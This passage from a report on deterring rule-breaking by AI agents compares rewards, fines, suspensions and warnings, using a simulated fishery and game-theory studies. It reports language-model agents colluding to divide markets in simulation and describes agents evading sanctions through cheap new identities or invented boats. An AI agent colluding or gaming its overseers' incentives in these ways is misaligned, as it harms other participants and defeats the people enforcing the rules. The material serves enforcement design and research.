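A violation earns 10, so an agent that compares payoffs should comply under all the strong versions and violate under all the weak ones. An agent that complies under both may be following the rule for another reason, and one that violates under both is not responding to the incentive. An agent that complies under a strong fine but not under a strong suspension probably gives too little weight to later losses.

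The condition without consequences keeps the audits, because agents may behave better simply when they know that someone is checking. The designer changes only one instrument at a time and gives all agents the same rule, information and starting position. Each simulation then has five steps:

1. The designer tells the agents the rule, the audit rate and the consequence of a flag, then asks them what a violation would cost them on average. An agent that cannot answer may fail to comply because it has misunderstood the threat.
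2. The agents fish and the designer audits them, while the software separately records every catch. This shows which flags were correct and which violations the audits missed.
3. After each period, the simulation ends with a probability of 10%. An agent that values each period equally should then treat future earnings as if its discount factor were 0.9. A known final period would remove the threat of suspension just before the end.
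4. The designer records violations, wrongful sanctions and total welfare.
5. In some runs, the designer announces halfway through that flags no longer have consequences. If agents then violate more often than those that never faced an incentive, the incentive may have crowded out their willingness to comply.

Suspensions may reduce total violations even if the threat of suspension deters nobody, because a suspended boat cannot overfish. The designer should therefore count violations per active boat and look separately at conduct before an agent's first flag, when the agent has faced only the threat.

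Estimating the false-flag rate requires a large sample because wrongful flags are rare. With 1,000 periods of compliant fishing and a true rate of 2%, the designer would expect about 20 wrongful flags, and the estimate would usually fall between 1% and 3%. That is precise enough to tell whether the rate is below 4.9%, the point at which permanent exclusion stops working. If agents can report each other, the designer should also measure how often they report compliant boats.

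Total welfare includes the agents' catches and outside earnings, minus the cost of audits and any damage to the stock. Fines and rewards cancel out in the total, but the designer should still record who pays them. Fishing time lost to suspension counts as a loss unless another boat takes the suspended boat's place.

Agents in the same simulation influence one another, so the designer should compare whole runs, as Rand and colleagues compared whole groups. If violation rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the designer needs about 30 runs of each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference. Five runs of each would reliably detect only a difference of about 40 points or more.

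The designer should repeat the test whenever a developer updates the model or a deployer changes its instructions or tools. The old and new versions should face the same conditions, including some unpublished scenarios, so that developers cannot train on them. A new model that catches more fish may also gain more from violating the rule, and a fine of 50 no longer deters an agent that gains more than 11.5. The designer should therefore measure the gain again before deciding that the model has become less responsive to sanctions.

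## Comparing and combining the instruments

All three instruments can deter violations in the running case, so the choice between them depends on who pays, who suffers from mistakes and what the designer must control. The table lists the smallest sufficient setting of each for 100 compliant agents. It excludes audits, which cost 50 per period with any of the three.

| | Reward after a clean audit | Fine for a flag | Suspension for a flag |
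|---|---|---|---|
| Size needed | 43.5 | 43.5 | 11 periods |
| Cost to the designer per period | pays 1,000 | collects 87 | pays nothing, but about 18 boats are idle |
| Harm to a wrongly flagged agent | misses a reward of 43.5 | loses 43.5 | loses access worth 48.9 |
| Power required | money, and audits that can confirm compliance | a way to collect from the agent or its deployer | control over access and identities |
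| What defeats it | an empty budget or invented boats | too few assets | a good alternative, leakage or cheap identities |

A wrongful flag costs an agent roughly the same under each instrument. But an agent that misses a reward keeps its ordinary income of 12, while a fined agent may have to borrow and a suspended one earns only 4 per period.

Sanctioning software agents can require unfamiliar kinds of power. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) translates fines into deductions from a learning agent's reward signal. Only the agent's developer can make these deductions. The paper also describes capability sanctions, such as cutting off an agent's communication channels, shared memory or tools. A platform that hosts the agents could impose capability sanctions, but a fishery office that sees only the boats could not.

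### Changing one condition at a time

Each row below changes one condition in the running case and leaves the audit rate at 25%.

| Change | Reward | Fine | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new identity costs 5 | works if the designer pays only real boats | works if the agent pays a deposit in advance | fails, with a deterrent of about 1.0 |
| Agents have assets of 20 | works | fails, with a deterrent of 4.6 | works |
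| The outside option is 10 | works | works without a deposit | fails, with a deterrent of about 3.5 |
| The designer has no budget | fails | works and can pay for the audits | works if someone else pays for the audits |
| The group needs every member | works | works | fails |

Cheap identities weaken exclusion, rewards and fines. A clean-audit reward pays an average of 10 per period, so a deployer could spend 5 to register a boat that doesn't exist, report no catch and make a profit. An agent fined 43.5 can abandon its name and buy another for 5, so someone must hold enough money to cover the fine before the agent starts fishing.

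That deposit becomes a problem when agents have a good outside option. With an outside option of 10, a compliant member that risks a fine still earns about 11.1 per period and stays. If it also has to fund a deposit, membership is worth only about 6.8 and it leaves. The fine therefore works with cheap identities or a good outside option, but not with both.

A designer with no budget can pay for the audits out of the 87 it collects in fines, but only as long as it keeps flagging compliant agents by mistake.

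When the group needs every member, the designer can penalize an agent by withholding something other than participation. In Blackledge et al., penalized agents lost their share of new equipment but could still fight. A capability sanction works similarly if the agent can do its part of the shared task without the tool it loses.

### Cost to the designer and cost to everyone

The instrument that costs the designer least may not be the best for the designer and agents together. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) study a population whose members tend to copy others with higher payoffs. An institution spends θ per cooperator to raise that cooperator's payoff by aθ, or θ per defector to lower that defector's payoff by âθ. Welfare is the total of all payoffs minus what the institution spends.

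A reward changes welfare directly by (a − 1)θ, which is zero if the money simply moves from the institution to the agent. A punishment always destroys (1 + â)θ. If the two are equally efficient, so that a = â, rewards produce at least as much welfare when

a ≥ (N − 2) / (N + 2(N − 1)H),

where N is the number of agents and H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1). For 100 agents, the threshold is about 0.09. Rewards therefore do better even if 90% of the money is lost on the way to the recipients.

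Punishment can work better than reward when it is much more efficient. In a numerical example with 100 agents, a reward that delivers 0.3 per unit spent works better than a punishment that removes 0.45 per unit, but at some incentive levels it works less well than a punishment that removes 0.6.

This result is weaker evidence against fines than it seems. A fine in the fishery transfers money without destroying anything, so the comparison applies better to penalties such as destroying a boat's nets. Nguyen and colleagues also count welfare only while the population contains both cooperators and defectors. This leaves out the period after everyone complies, when the institution keeps paying rewards, including whatever is lost in delivering them, but has no one left to punish.

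Their analysis also gives a reason to avoid intermediate incentives, because welfare is highest when the incentive is either zero or close to the amount that just cancels the gain from defecting. The best level of punishment was often zero unless cooperation was extremely valuable. In the example where it was positive, the benefit of cooperation was 25 times its cost. When rewards are worth more to recipients than they cost, the reward that maximises welfare can be much larger than the cheapest one that achieves a target level of cooperation.

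### Combining all three

Suppose the fishery's agents have only 20 to lose and can earn 10 elsewhere. Neither a fine nor exclusion is enough alone, but the designer can use both. The combined deterrent follows in four steps:

1. A fine of 20 raises the expected cost of a violation by 0.23 × 20 = 4.6.
2. A compliant member earns 12 and loses an average of 0.4 to mistaken fines, so membership pays 1.6 more per period than leaving. After discounting and the risk of wrongful exclusion, a place is worth 1.6 / 0.118 ≈ 13.6 more than the outside option.
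3. Permanent exclusion from the next period adds 0.9 × 0.23 × 13.6 ≈ 2.8.
4. The total is 7.4, which leaves a gap of 2.6.

The designer can close the gap with a reward of about 4.1 for each clean audit. A compliant agent receives this with probability 0.23, so the designer expects to pay about 0.94 per period. A violator gives up this 0.94 on average in the current period, and an excluded agent also forfeits all its future rewards, which adds another 1.65 to the deterrent. Each unit the designer expects to pay therefore adds 2.75 units of deterrence.

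| Instruments | Reward per clean audit | Expected outlay per compliant agent and period |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 43.5 | 10 |
| Reward and a fine of 20 | 23.5 | 5.4 |
| Reward and permanent exclusion | 10.2 | 2.4 |
| All three | 4.1 | 0.94 |

Exclusion saves more than the fine because it makes each reward serve as an incentive more than once. Poor agents have nothing left to lose after their first fine, and exclusion solves this problem by preventing them from violating again. Leaving a margin for error by deterring a gain of 11 instead of 10 would raise the expected outlay by only 0.36.

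Duong, Durbac and Han (2023), in *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, prove that mixing rewards and punishments can guarantee the same level of cooperation at a lower cost. Their proof does not rely on the fishery's particular numbers, but the size of the saving depends on the details.

For example, if an excluded agent could return at a cost of 5, the reward would have to rise to about 19 and the outlay to 4.4. Replacing permanent exclusion with an 11-period suspension would raise the reward to about 6.5 and the outlay to 1.5, provided deployers restored the 20 units before their agents returned.

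More auditing may be cheaper still. If the designer audited about 36% of agents, the fine and permanent exclusion would be enough without a reward. For 100 agents, the extra audits would cost 22 per period, compared with 94 for the rewards. However, a compliant agent would be wrongly excluded after 35 periods on average instead of 50. The reward is the better choice if the designer cannot audit more or wants to spare compliant agents those extra mistakes.

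### Rewards first, penalties later

The designer can also use the instruments in sequence. *First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) shows that an institution with a fixed budget should reward cooperators while they are rare and punish defectors once cooperators are common, because this concentrates the budget on a few agents in both cases.

In a group of five, suppose each player can contribute 1 to a pool that is doubled and shared equally. A player gains 0.6 by free riding instead of contributing. An institution with 0.6 to spend on rewards can make contributing worthwhile for a lone contributor, but it needs 3 once all five contribute. Punishment follows the opposite pattern if each unit spent takes one unit from the target. The institution needs 0.6 to punish a lone free rider and 3 when nobody contributes.

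| Policy | Budget needed to turn full defection into full cooperation | Budget needed to protect full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Penalties only | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Rewards, then penalties | 1.55 | 0.6 |

The best point for an institution to switch from rewards to penalties is when half the population cooperates, whatever the budget or the value of the public good. If a unit spent on penalties has more effect than a unit spent on rewards, the institution should switch earlier. A sudden switch does better than moving the money gradually.

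Chen and colleagues also simulated 10,000 players on a grid, each interacting with four neighbours. The policy still worked when they added errors in perception and implementation. It established cooperation more easily when the institution responded to conditions in each neighbourhood instead of to the population average. Restoring full cooperation after one player defected cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more with rewards alone, because the institution had to keep paying everyone else.

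The running case has no such budget constraint on penalties, since the designer can fine every flagged agent. The order of rewards and fines matters if the designer's capacity is limited. If it can process only five fines per period and all 100 agents violate, audits flag 25 and each violator has only a 5% chance of being fined. A fine of 43.5 then creates a deterrent of about 2. Once no more than 13 agents violate, audits flag about five per period on average, and the designer can process nearly all of them. It should therefore pay rewards until about 87% comply, rather than 50%, and then switch to fines.

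Even then, a designer may not need rewards. If the boats cannot collude, announcing the order in which the designer will process violators may be enough, because of Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's multiplication effect.

Deployers may also anticipate the switch from rewards to fines. In the fishery, the switch would cut a compliant agent's earnings from 22 to about 11.1, so a group of deployers could gain by keeping compliance just below the threshold. The players in Chen and colleagues' model copy successful neighbours and cannot plan ahead in this way. Rewards also attract newcomers, some of whom might leave or cheat after the switch.

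Chen and colleagues' model recommends switching from rewards to punishments as contributions rise, but they describe experiments in which players and team leaders often switched as contributions fell. They leave open whether the participants were making a mistake or responding to something the model omits.

The choice between penalties and exclusion can also depend on how many agents break the rule. *Evolutionary dynamics in the public goods games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) models enforcers that punish or exclude defectors depending on how many there are. Cooperators can survive where they would otherwise disappear, but some populations settle into a mixture of strategies or a repeating cycle instead of full cooperation.

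### Warnings before suspension

Many groups that manage a shared resource start with a mild sanction and increase it after repeated violations. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom included these graduated sanctions among eight design principles she drew from long-lasting fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies*, edited by Ingram and Hong (2009), she recalls being puzzled that the first sanction was often too small to make a violation unprofitable, which contradicted what she knew from the economics of crime.

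Her explanation is that the first sanction provides information. The offender learns that somebody noticed, and the others are reassured that violations are noticed. The sanction also leaves room for an honest mistake. This matters in groups whose members keep the rule as long as they believe most others do.

In the fishery, a warning helps if agents underestimate the detection rate. An agent that believes audits catch 5% of violations, when they actually catch 25%, would ignore a fine of 50 because it would see a deterrent of only 1.5. One early flag might correct its estimate. An agent that already knows the rate learns nothing from a warning. If the warning is free, this agent can violate for four periods on average before the first flag, for a total gain of 40. If it can buy a new identity for 5, it can then start again.

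A permanent warning followed by permanent exclusion gave a deterrent of only about 2.1. Auditing warned agents in every period raises it to about 5.9, and adding a fine of about 21 at the first flag raises it to 10. This combination needs a smaller first fine than the 43.5 required for a fine alone, but it offers compliant agents little protection. After one mistaken flag, they face an 8% chance of another in every period, so they remain members for about 62 periods on average, compared with 50 under immediate exclusion.

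#### Historical evidence

Ostrom reports that Michael Cox coded 33 studies of her design principles and found 73% moderately or highly supportive. That figure covers the principles as a whole, so it is weak evidence about graduated sanctions alone.

*Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) examined the written rules of 24 historical commons, many of which lasted for centuries. The share of graduated sanctions was 7% in the Netherlands, 1% in Spain and zero in England. In the Netherlands and Spain, fewer than half of the rules carried a sanction. De Moor and colleagues suggest that users who helped make the rules needed sanctions less, and that sanctions took resources to design and enforce.

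Where graduated sanctions existed, they could become severe. In Coevorden in 1617, a person who put unbranded animals on the common paid one daalder, then another if the animals were still unbranded eight days later. If the person failed to comply again, the authorities confiscated the animals. A quarter of the graduated sanctions in Coevorden's rules concerned unbranded horses, unburied dead animals, or neglected fences and ditches, all of which were immediate threats to crops or livestock.

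Spanish commons more often varied the sanction with the circumstances, such as whether an offence happened at night or who committed it. A fishery could similarly charge a larger fine for entering a spawning ground during the breeding season, even for a first offence.

These records show that a common could last a long time with few written graduated sanctions. They do not rule out spoken warnings, which would have left no trace in the archives. The study also had no comparison group of commons that failed early.

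Simulations do not consistently favour mild first sanctions either. Shimao and Nakamaru (2013), in *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, found that strict punishment promoted more cooperation than graduated punishment in a spatially structured population.

#### Ladders for AI agents

A warning can change an agent's conduct only if the agent remembers it or its deployer responds. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, starts with warnings, then limits how often an agent can contribute, then suspends its privileges and finally bans it. For agents without memory, the later steps still limit damage by restricting or ending their contributions. The protocol allows for occasional malfunctions and, at higher penalty levels, notifies the deployer so that the deployer can pause and repair the agent.

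In the *Institutional AI* paper on collusion, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a ladder that combined warnings, rising fines, credits for good conduct and temporary suspensions. In their simulated markets, pairs of language models decided how much of several goods to sell and could collude by dividing the markets between them. With the ladder, severe collusion occurred in 5.6% of cases over 90 runs, compared with 50% without it. Prohibiting collusion in the prompt produced no reliable improvement.

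This experiment is good evidence that enforcement can work where an instruction fails, at least when violations can be detected from market data. It does not show that gradual escalation was responsible, because it did not compare gradual escalation with an immediate fine or suspension of similar strength.

An agent's record can also help separate mistakes from abuse. In Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, the best mechanism removed half as many good agents as the naive one while removing the same share of bad agents. A designer should probably use a mild first sanction when violations are often accidental and flags are unreliable, but not when one violation can do lasting damage or agents can easily erase their records.

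### A decision procedure

If the designer cannot simply block the violation, it can choose an incentive by following these steps:

1. **Measure the gain.** Run agents without consequences and record how much more they earn by breaking the rule. Use a high estimate if gains vary, because an incentive set for the average agent will miss those with the most to gain.
2. **Measure detection and error.** Test the audits on known violations and known compliant conduct. Divide the gain by the difference between the detection and false-flag rates to find how much a flag must cost an agent. If the difference is close to zero, improve the audits before choosing an instrument.
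3. **Check what can be taken.** Find out how much the designer could collect immediately after a flag, including from the deployer. If this covers the required loss, a fine may be enough. Check that a compliant agent would still want to stay after paying for any deposit and occasional mistaken fines.
4. **Check whether access can be closed.** Estimate what an excluded agent could earn, including through leakage, and what a new identity would cost. Exclusion can take no more than the value of a place or the price of returning, whichever is lower. Check also that the group can manage without the agent and that exclusion would not cut anyone off from a necessity.
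5. **Choose, then combine if necessary.** Use one instrument if it is sufficient and its mistakes are tolerable. Otherwise, calculate the deterrent from the largest collectable fine and exclusion together, and compare the cost of closing any gap with rewards or more audits. If neither is affordable, reduce the gain from violation, for example by limiting the size of a boat's hold.
6. **Test the combination.** Compare it with its separate parts in a simulation, and include agents that can change identities, file false reports and anticipate a switch from rewards to penalties. Measure wrongful sanctions as well as violations, and repeat the test when the agents or their alternatives change.
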